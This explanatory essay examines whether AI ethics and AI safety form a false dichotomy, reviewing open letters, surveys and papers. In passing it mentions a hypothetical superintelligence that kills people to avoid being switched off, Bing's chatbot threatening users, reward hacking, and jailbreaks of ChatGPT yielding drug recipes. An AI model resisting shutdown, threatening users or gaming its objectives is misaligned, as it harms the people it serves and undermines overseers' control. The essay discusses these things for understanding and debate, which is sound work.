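# Is "AI ethics versus AI safety" a false dichotomy? The critiques and their evidence

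## The two camps and the four claims made against the story

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and companies' lack of accountability. People in AI safety work on keeping increasingly capable systems under human control and on preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. Since about 2022, journalists and researchers have often described the two as hostile camps. Others have replied that the split is a false dichotomy, a choice presented as exclusive and exhaustive when it is neither.

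The claim that "AI ethics versus AI safety" is a false dichotomy can mean several things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the two fields and of how so many people came to see them as opponents.

### The two fields

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Both, he writes, study how AI affects society and how to make the outcome good. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers concentrate on present technology and its biased outputs, deepfakes, privacy problems, intellectual property disputes and carbon footprint.

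Both camps took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*, though each drew on older work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that outthink people and pursue goals nobody intended. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with available resources, gave people a moral reason to put this problem first. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then turned the concern into engineering tasks. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

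AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, and gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause documented harm. It usually focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its remedies include regulation, participation by affected people and changes to the software. If a hiring system rejects qualified women, then on Roytburg and Miller's account a safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will see an old inequality that the employer's data and habits have passed on to the system. Many people in each field would make both diagnoses.

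The institutions differ too. AI ethics has two main academic conferences, both founded in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. This affected how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of the two conferences, but for safety they had to extend an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, partly because so much safety work first appears as preprints and blog posts. They also found that the safety papers dealt primarily with technical matters such as robustness and adversarial attacks, although the field is popularly associated with extinction.

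"AI safety" can also cover everything that might go wrong with AI. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses it this way and treats AI ethics as one subfield. Someone who says that ethics is part of safety may therefore be reporting a finding about the two communities, or may just be using the term in its wide sense. Here the term has its narrow sense. Another common pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", no longer fits well. Häggström proposes dropping them because many leading experts think that the critical event could come this decade.

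### How the story spread

On 10 August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that AI ethics and AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to do what people want) were two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers thought that alignment researchers neglected real problems in favour of future ones that might never arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded that some people in long-term policy did tend to ignore or minimise present harms. Many alignment researchers saw the ethics work at large companies as public relations, though Piper added that many of them said the same of colleagues in their own camp.

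The same article contains much of the case against the division. Piper pointed out that the two groups often work on similar problems, because understanding a model's inner workings better helps people catch it both when it misleads and when it discriminates. She described alignment as the problem of bias on a far larger scale, since in both cases society hands decisions to systems that nobody fully understands. She wrote that the battle "doesn't have to exist" and could imagine an AI field like climate science, where researchers who study today's warming don't condemn those who model the worst case. She thought the infighting happened because other people's projects look like a threat when public attention and money feel short, but this was her instinct and she had no data for it.

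Piper did not contradict herself by distinguishing the two camps and urging them to stop fighting. The climate comparison illustrates how the field could be, but it is not evidence that the two groups were already one.

In November of the same year, Scott Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that AI ethics and AI alignment are two communities that "despise each other", like the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival splinter groups in a Monty Python film. People still quote the joke. Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who was spending a year at OpenAI, told his audience, a student club in Austin, that he had worked on AI safety for only five months. The joke depends on two factions that want the same thing, but he went on to describe camps with different concerns. After warning that he was oversimplifying radically, he said that ethics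 people worry about racist AI and greedy companies and are almost entirely on the political left, while alignment people, often centrists or libertarians, think the main issue is a superintelligence that kills everyone. He wanted a single scientific field covering "the entire spectrum of worries". When Häggström retold the story in 2024, he replaced "AI alignment" with "AI safety", which makes the quarrel sound wider, because Aaronson had used "safety" for the whole subject.

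Two open letters in the spring of 2023 then brought the dispute to a much larger public. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed. Most of the anger was about two of the letter's questions, whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. But questions about propaganda and job losses come just before these, and the letter's demands include watermarks for synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. The first work in its notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of ever larger language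 models.

The people who wrote that paper, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation and replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute. DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which it noted the 2021 paper had already proposed, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". It blamed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future, and listed three ongoing harms that it said the letter left out: worker exploitation and mass data theft; the explosion of synthetic media; and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

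The charge is fair on the first count, since the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data. It is too strong on the second, because the letter's first rhetorical question concerns machine-made propaganda and the letter asks for watermarks. On power, the institute and DAIR agreed that these decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". DAIR added that they should not fall to academics enjoying an "AI summer" either, and that gig workers, artists and migrants at digital borders should have a say. The two still flatly disagreed about where the danger lies. DAIR saw the companies as the danger and thought talk of powerful minds helped them dodge responsibility.

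The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm that people already feel, and counted ethicists in the center's coalition. A few of the signatories fit that description, such as Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's center for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who later co-wrote the comparison of the two literatures discussed above. Even so, Häggström records a surge of complaints after the two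 letters that talk of extinction was taking up attention that present harms needed, which is known as the distraction claim.

The story of two opposing camps has lasted. Bo and colleagues wrote in 2026 of "two dominant yet divisive camps", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote of a "responsible AI divide", meaning a continuing struggle over attention, funding and preparedness.

### What the critics claim

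Critics of the two-camp story tend to make four claims together: many people hold both concerns, the problems are connected, the policy goals are shared, and there are more than two groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make at least three of these claims in adjoining pages of *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Each claim could be true while the others are false. For example, if the problems were closely connected but almost nobody worked on both, the division would still exist, and the connection would be a reason to worry about it.

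Surveys can test the claim that many people hold both concerns. The claim gains support if people who worry more about bias also tend to worry more about loss of control. It loses support if people who worry more about one tend to worry less about the other, or if few researchers report both. Personal testimony can show that some people hold both concerns, but not how many. Survey results may also depend on the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Häggström quotes, thinks that bias and discrimination need urgent attention but that digital minds replacing humanity are the more serious threat. A survey that asks only whether people are worried will count him as evidence of overlap, while one that asks them to divide a budget between the two concerns may place him in one camp.

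The claim that the problems are connected could mean that they share a cause, such as the systems Piper describes that nobody understands or audits, or that one remedy helps with both, or that the first kind of harm makes the second more likely. The best evidence would be a technique or rule developed for one kind of harm that demonstrably reduces the other, or a real case in which one led to the other. Remedies that fail to transfer would count against the claim, and remedies that relieve one problem but worsen the other would count against it more strongly. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence because the two sides can use the same words for different goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find a strong interest in explaining AI systems on both sides, but ethics researchers ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers more often want to monitor and control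 the model from the inside. For example, a bank might understand its model perfectly and still refuse to tell applicants why it rejected them.

Agreement in principle is weak evidence of shared policy goals, since nobody opposes accountability. Stronger evidence would be both sides backing the same specific measure and continuing to back it when they have to give up something else they want, for instance when legislators will pass only half of a bill. It would count against the claim if they dropped their support at that point, or if they wanted the same measures but ranked them in opposite order. The exchange over the pause letter provides a little evidence both ways. Both parties wanted watermarks, but DAIR backed rules that would force companies to disclose training data and model designs, and it responded to the proposed pause by saying that how fast to run was not the only choice. Even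 perfect agreement on policy would leave open whether people agree on anything else, because a person who fears for her job and a person who fears extinction can both want audits.

The claim that there are more than two groups would gain support if a person's view of extinction risk predicted little about their views on other issues, such as company power or openly released models. It would also gain support if many people who worry about AI were represented by neither field. It would be weaker if the answer to one question predicted most of the others. The count also depends on who is included. Häggström adds a third pole, the accelerationists, whose main fear is that caution and regulation will slow AI down. They are part of the debate, but the two-camp story is about people who worry about what AI will do, so adding a group that mostly does not worry about this doesn't refute it.

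### Overlap and distinctness

A dichotomy can fail because some people are on both sides or because some are on neither. Evidence that many people hold both concerns supports the first objection, and evidence of further groups supports the second. Connected problems and shared policies bear instead on whether the two groups have any good reason to fight, since even entirely distinct groups may have none.

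Overlap between the two camps also does not erase the distinction between them. Many musicians play both the violin and the piano, but the two instruments still have different teachers and repertoires. If forty of a hundred researchers work only on ethics, forty only on safety and twenty on both, the twenty show that one person can do both, but the other eighty still work on only one. Even if all hundred shared both concerns, half might put present harms first and half catastrophe. The choice would no longer be either/or, but the group would still be split by emphasis.

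Few people defend the strict version of the dichotomy. Piper called the two groups camps, but in the same article she described them as working on similar problems. Aaronson described a spectrum and its two ends. Häggström accepts grey areas but still sees a real division of labour. They claim that most people in these fields work mainly on one set of problems and think it the more pressing. Refuting that would take more than a handful of counterexamples. It would take figures on what proportion of people fit the pattern, along with some account of what people do when they have to choose.

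The first large counts found both overlap and separation between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by the keywords in their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed, meaning their papers had keywords from both fields. Yet 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category, a measure that network researchers call homophily. How strongly this second figure supports separation depends on how mixed authors were counted. The two figures need not conflict, since a researcher can take up the other field's topics and keep writing papers with the same colleagues.

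## The argument that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected problems

The claim that the two fields work on connected problems predates the dispute over the open letters. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns a mistake. These terms roughly correspond to AI ethics and AI safety.

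Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that people who worry about the long term should look at present work, because the research directions, policies and collaborations established now could significantly affect what happens later. They added that people who worry about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The first argument is stronger because it is a causal claim. If regulators never gain the power to inspect hiring software, for example, they will have no inspectors and no habit of inspecting when far more capable systems arrive. The second shows only that one group has a skill the other could borrow, which could be true even if their problems were unrelated.

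The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* adds that each focus has its own weakness. Near-term work tends to be reactive. Many people accepted that algorithmic bias was serious only after well-publicised failures, such as racial bias in software that rated candidates for parole, and learning this way becomes more harmful as AI is used in more important settings. Planning for human-level AI rests on such broad assumptions that it offers little guidance for decisions today. The essay calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are plain it is often too late to change them. It recommends studying applications 5 to 15 years ahead. That is a good reason to work on problems between the two camps' concerns, and it implies that few people were doing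 so.

### Four dimensions behind the two labels

The labels themselves caused some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used them for several things at once. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so its two terms were not even opposites. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

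- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

A study of whether crime-prediction software could entrench inequality between neighbourhoods for generations would be near-term in the capabilities it examines, since police forces already use such software, but long-term in its impacts, because the harm would outlast the software. Its certainty would be mixed, because researchers can now examine the biased police records that go into these systems, but nobody has watched the effects build up over fifty years. Its extremity would be intermediate, since whole cities could suffer but humanity would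 survive. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask much the same question about current systems and lasting injustice, and they worry that researchers may neglect it because it fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label.

This refutes the claim that the two categories cover everything, but it is much weaker evidence that the problems at either end are connected. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the division is real. They note that the dimensions depend on one another, since anyone who looks for the largest possible harms usually has to accept speculative evidence, and they suggest that this tension may be a central driver of the split. The split also reflects moral disagreements, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, or whether the worst off should come first. Other disagreements are factual, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can do useful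 work now on systems that don't exist. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared working on such systems now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Clearer terms can at least show people what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon as evidence against Nick Bostrom's warnings. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over whether work on the risk was important and tractable at the time.

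Seth Baum had proposed a different division. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, he would replace the dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between "societalists", who care about AI's effects on society, and "intellectualists", who care about the challenge of building it. Baum sides with the societalists. His proposal may help presentists and futurists unite against a common opponent, but they could still be working on unrelated problems.

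### When the long term became a few years

When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, the labels "near-term" and "long-term" still roughly matched when people expected the problems to arise. The most thorough forecast of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, with a very wide spread. By 2024, Häggström reported, many estimates had dropped to single-digit years, and they tended to be shorter closer to San Francisco. This may be because people there know more, or because those who expect a breakthrough soon move there to work on it, so it isn't safe to treat the short forecasts as settled.

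The labels "near-term" and "long-term" now mislead in both directions. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if they haven't already. One of the moral disagreements also loses much of its force. Caring about advanced AI once seemed to require weighing distant generations against people alive now. If the critical moment is five years away, the people at risk are mostly the same people who face biased lenders and employers today, and concern for them doesn't depend on longtermism.

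The disagreement about evidence remains, however, because a sceptic can doubt a short forecast as easily as a long one. Short forecasts may also intensify the rivalry. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that only someone who expects slow progress can hope to solve today's problems first. Short forecasts have a mixed effect on Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument, because rules that governments write now are more likely to still be in force when advanced AI arrives, but good habits have less time to spread from one generation of systems to the next.

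People can agree that both current and long-term risks matter and still disagree about priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. But the title continues *not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, where AGI is artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth).

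### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

A stronger connection would be causal, with present harms themselves leading to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this idea in the most detail. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The best-known example is Bostrom's superintelligent paperclip-making machine, which might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

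AI ethics already studies most of the disruptions she has in mind, including manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, to explain how these disruptions could combine. A disturbance begins in one place, such as a fault in one model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. It grows because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effect feeds back into its cause. For instance, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. Eventually the whole system reaches a threshold at which a small push has a very large effect.

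Kasirzadeh then tells a story set in 2040. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into internet-connected household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves.

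Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and riots follow. After years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation, people are too divided to restore order together. AI errors that were minor in calm conditions now spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond jointly. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

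Some steps in this sequence are more plausible than others. Distrust would plausibly slow the repairs, and unstable markets would plausibly make a blackout worse. Discrimination and other rights violations are part of the background, but no particular step depends on them. The trigger is a coordinated attack on the electricity supply of three continents, which most people would call a catastrophe whatever had come before it. Kasirzadeh could answer that a smaller shock would be enough once society is sufficiently fragile, but the scenario assumes that degree of fragility. She also concedes in a note that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. Her argument therefore connects only part of AI ethics with AI safety, since some harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, can be gravely unjust without leading to anything worse.

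She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most of what closed in 2020 reopened, so it does little to show that they can't be reversed. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, she replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulation, neither of which has been built yet.

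Ethics researchers might object instead that accumulative risk only relabels their own concerns. They opposed mass surveillance long before anyone listed it as a step towards collapse, and their reasons don't depend on that link. A prisoner denied parole because of a biased score has been wronged whether or not a catastrophe follows. The new label could even do harm if governments came to care about such wrongs only when they threatened everybody.

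The accumulative hypothesis adds to a list of separate harms the claim that they interact and that their joint effect can exceed their sum. Someone who believed this would spend more on watching the connections between sectors, much as financial regulators track systemic risk, and might rank a modest harm that spreads above a worse one that doesn't. Many ethics researchers would reject that ranking, which suggests that the hypothesis does more than rename present harms. The objection that it only renames them is stronger when it comes to evidence, because nobody has measured the interaction, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and how to quantify them. She concludes that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but the probabilities of both are unknown.

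### Safety problems in systems already in use

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real accidents that fit the definitions of three of the five problems in the 2016 engineering agenda. All their cases predate ChatGPT.

Raji and Dobbe use two fatal car crashes to illustrate safe exploration, which means keeping a system from doing harm while it learns. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the test driver had been looking at a phone. Better detection and a plan for inattentive drivers may not have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber already had a way for managers to review drivers' behaviour, but according to the crash investigators they rarely used it, and Raji and Dobbe report that the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety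 culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he had come to rely on the automation and took no action.

The cases about side effects fit the engineering picture even less well, because a better objective function would not help the people harmed. The 2016 agenda defines an accident as a harmful result that the designers did not intend. But when Netflix exposed subscribers' records in a contest to improve its recommendations, its commercial interest conflicted with its customers' privacy, and it took a lawsuit to protect them. Other harms occur while a system is still being built. Poorly paid workers label graphic material so that models can learn from it, and facial recognition requires millions of images of faces, often gathered without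 regard for privacy.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the third problem, scalable oversight, with a project at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and published studies. A new drug then changed lung cancer treatment based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had the disease. Watson's recommendations did not adapt to so few cases. The project closed before any physician used it to treat a real patient.

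These cases are the best evidence so far for the connection because they really happened and the safety vocabulary fits them at least partly. But Raji and Dobbe picked three problems and then looked for examples, so their cases can't show how often the vocabulary fits. None of the cases involves a machine that deceived anyone or resisted control. They link AI ethics firmly to the engineering side of safety, where researchers worry about accidents, but only by analogy to worries about superintelligence. The Tesla crash provides the best analogy, because an off switch protects nobody unless someone is ready to press it, and that would also be true of a much more powerful system.

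Raji and Dobbe think safety research focuses too much on the developer's control over the system and too little on the organisation around it and the people it affects. In their view, AI ethics and AI safety would converge only if safety researchers changed how they work.

### Whether a shared cause means a shared remedy

Bristow and colleagues name competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI as roots of harm that both camps want to address. Even if the critics are right about these causes, a measure that helps one camp may not help the other. For example, a factory that skimps on maintenance may slowly poison a river and also blow up. An inspector with the power to close the factory reduces both dangers because she can act on the bad management that causes them. A filter on the outflow pipe protects only the river, and a blast wall protects only the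 neighbours.

Some forms of accountability address both present harms and catastrophic risks, while others mainly help with one. Independent testing before release could catch both a discriminatory model and a dangerous one. Liability works well for discrimination because a court can make a company pay its victims. It can't compensate anyone after human extinction, though it might still deter smaller accidents that could lead to it. A rule that slowed new releases to counter commercial pressure would give everyone more time for testing but do little for people whom existing systems already harm.

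Opacity is the most common example of a cause shared by present harms and catastrophic risks, and some methods for addressing it do seem to transfer. Kasirzadeh cites the path from interpretable models, which researchers developed for social risks, to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a network. Safety researchers hope to use mechanistic interpretability against existential risks. But even a perfect method would not require a bank to explain its decisions to the applicants it rejects.

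Some remedies conflict with each other. Privacy law protected the patients in Houston, but it also deprived Watson of data that might have made it safer to use. Kasirzadeh herself prescribes different institutions for her two paths, with centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risk and a network of sector monitors for accumulative risk, combined in tiers. Yet central control of advanced AI gives a few people a great deal of power, which is one of the things ethics researchers fear most.

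This may be why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging particular problems but are more cautious about bridging communities or worldviews. Their survey found that researchers in both fields also worry about inadequate governance. But they acknowledge that merging the communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, since separate lines of inquiry can identify different problems.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) make a case for cooperation between the two sides that doesn't depend on a shared remedy. They borrow from corporate risk management, which sorts risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower overall impact. They argue that planners should consider all the risks together and respond to each in proportion to its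 size. They compare the dispute to one at a chemical company, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business can survive. Competent managers would plan for both. The analogy makes the dispute seem unnecessary, but the company would still need a different plan for each problem.

The grid also leaves out the hardest part, the likelihood of runaway AI, which is what people disagree about. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, a one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths, and a one in ten chance comes to 800 million. Whether extinction takes priority over everything else can depend on which probability is used. Bristow and colleagues say this disagreement is arguably a root difference between the camps, since one side thinks uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible and the other considers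 its probability negligible for the foreseeable future.

Sætra and Danaher know that some critics would refuse to use their grid. These critics see the choice of which risks to include as political, and they think that giving extinction its own square lends respectability to people they distrust. Emily Bender has said that those who warn about extinction are "not natural allies". Arguing that the problems are connected will not persuade critics who object to working with those people.

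A more direct objection from the safety side is that the two fields are solving vastly different problems. Piper described alignment as the problem of bias on a far larger scale, but the difference may not be one of scale. A discriminatory lending model can do only one kind of damage, at worst scoring every loan unfairly. A capable system with goals of its own might do almost anything, and a method for making loan scores fair offers little help in stopping it. People who think catastrophe is the default outcome may even regard a powerful AI that merely reproduced today's racism as a lucky escape, a view unlikely to win over ethics researchers.

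This objection was stronger when most AI systems did one job. The same general-purpose language model can put a stereotype into a job reference and mislead its operator, and Häggström finds the continuities between the fields most obvious in work on such models. Both fields can therefore study the same models, but the same solution may not work for both problems. The objection also assumes that catastrophe is likely by default, so it will persuade few people who are not already worried about catastrophe.

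Even if the two fields address different problems, they can cooperate by each supporting some of the other's goals. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, propose a form of agreement that does not require shared reasons. The two groups may also meet the same resistance. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper; she says the company fired her, and Google says she resigned. Safety researchers have reason to find this alarming. Most people already understand why racism matters, and an employer that has lost patience with warnings about it will find warnings about machines escaping human control much stranger.

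## Essays by people who hold both concerns

When CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 why he had not spoken up for Gebru in 2020, he said her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Hinton had just resigned from Google to speak freely about that prospect, and he was one of the two lead signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

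Two of the center's research fellows thought he should not have put it that way. Jacqueline Harding, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers, wrote in The Boston Globe on 14 July 2023 that large-scale risks from future systems deserve very serious attention, and they applauded Hinton's resignation. But they wanted people to stop using those risks to draw attention away from surveillance, lost jobs, biased policing and the use of artists' work without consent.

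Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticised one of the most famous people on their own side, which is better evidence that they hold both concerns than a polite sentence about bias in an essay on extinction would be. They also accepted part of DAIR's argument about hype. They wrote that talk of large-scale risk may be little more than free advertising for AI companies unless regulation follows, and that companies that claim to want regulation have resisted rules that would interfere with their business, such as limits on training data.

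Hinton's view is less dismissive than his answer to CNN suggests, since he also wants people to confront bias urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, of maliciously cutting the 14 words that make this point from the end of a Hinton sentence they quoted in a 2024 paper. Even the full sentence does not answer the fellows' objection. CNN had asked about a colleague who lost her job after raising concerns, and someone who thinks extinction is the greater danger can still object to her losing it. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Hinton was not one of them.

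Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that both kinds of harm arise because corporations profit from putting their own interests ahead of everyone else's. They say that companies racing to turn research models into products will not make sure the models are safe or unbiased, and that companies build systems to collect consumer data because it sells. They see one area of inquiry where others see two. But their argument is general, and they describe no case in which the same incentive both produced a present harm and brought a catastrophe closer.

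### Cases behind the shared cause

Brauner and Chan (2023) volunteered to help construct the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They wrote *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time on 10 August, to answer the complaint they heard most often, that the statement distracted from present harms. They call the choice between addressing present harms and extinction risk a false dichotomy because both problems "share a common core".

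One part of that core is technical, since nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Brauner and Chan's example is an algorithm that a health system used to allocate care. The designers wanted to find the patients in greatest need, but they used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. This is what safety researchers mean by a badly specified objective, and it harmed people whom ethics researchers set out to protect. The example connects the two concerns well, but only up to a point, because anyone who compared the algorithm's choices with patients' actual health could find the fault, whereas the systems that safety researchers fear most could hide theirs.

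The other part is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax administration relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty. The second case is harder for Harding and Kirk-Giannini to explain, because a tax office is not a corporation. Brauner and Chan can explain it, since a public body that wants to save money and answers to nobody may be as careless as a company. The Soviet Union also built dangerous nuclear and biological weapons, although it had no shareholders. If the shared cause is unaccountable power of any kind, it explains more cases, but it applies to so much besides AI that it explains less about AI in particular.

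Brauner and Chan propose four remedies:

- Democratic oversight of computing power and data.
- Independent audits of AI laboratories.
- Meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, with a ban on the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons.
- A shift of money from making systems smarter to making them safer and studying their effects on society.

An independent audit could well have caught the Dutch profiles. Monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, an example they give of the first remedy, probably would not have, because scoring benefit claims takes very little of it. They concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and end by asking people with different motivations to cooperate.

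Häggström ends with a call to unite, based on a different argument that he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Alexander wrote that users had already got round its safeguards and obtained drug recipes and racist slurs. He concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them should be on the same side, because neither group will get what it wants until companies can control their systems.

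The jailbreaks are a good example of a technical failure that matters to both groups. But the argument will appeal more to someone who thinks the danger comes from the machine than to someone who, like DAIR, thinks it comes from the company, because giving a company better control over its product doesn't help if the company is the problem.

The later version of Häggström's essay, a 2026 book chapter with the same title, says that the perceived conflict is based mostly on misunderstandings. He means the belief that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources, which surveys and experiments can test. In the 2024 version, he says that whether existential risk from AI is real is perhaps an even more crucial question. People can disagree about that without misunderstanding each other. The ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called the risk a ghost story, and Häggström admits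 that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere.

Häggström sees ethics and safety as natural allies against the accelerationists, but he acknowledges that people have proposed every other pairing. At a public debate in June 2023, the organisers put Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, on the same team as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, against two people worried about extinction. Torres pairs safety with accelerationism because both have roots in the same futurist movements and because Torres expects safety advocates to join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström once found this pairing absurd, but he now grants that there is some evidence for it, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and raced ahead anyway.

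### Journalists who reject the two-camp story

Lovely spent five months on his cover story for the winter 2024 issue of the socialist magazine Jacobin, and interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people. He makes all four of the critics' claims in some form. As evidence of shared policy goals, he notes that both Gebru and researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, want better protection for whistleblowers, and that the ethics researcher Joy Buolamwini supports the campaign against killer robots, which many safety advocates have long backed. Like Häggström, he counts the accelerationists, whom he calls "boosters", as a third camp. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post on his newsletter Obsolete, he writes that the quarrel hides a more meaningful divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

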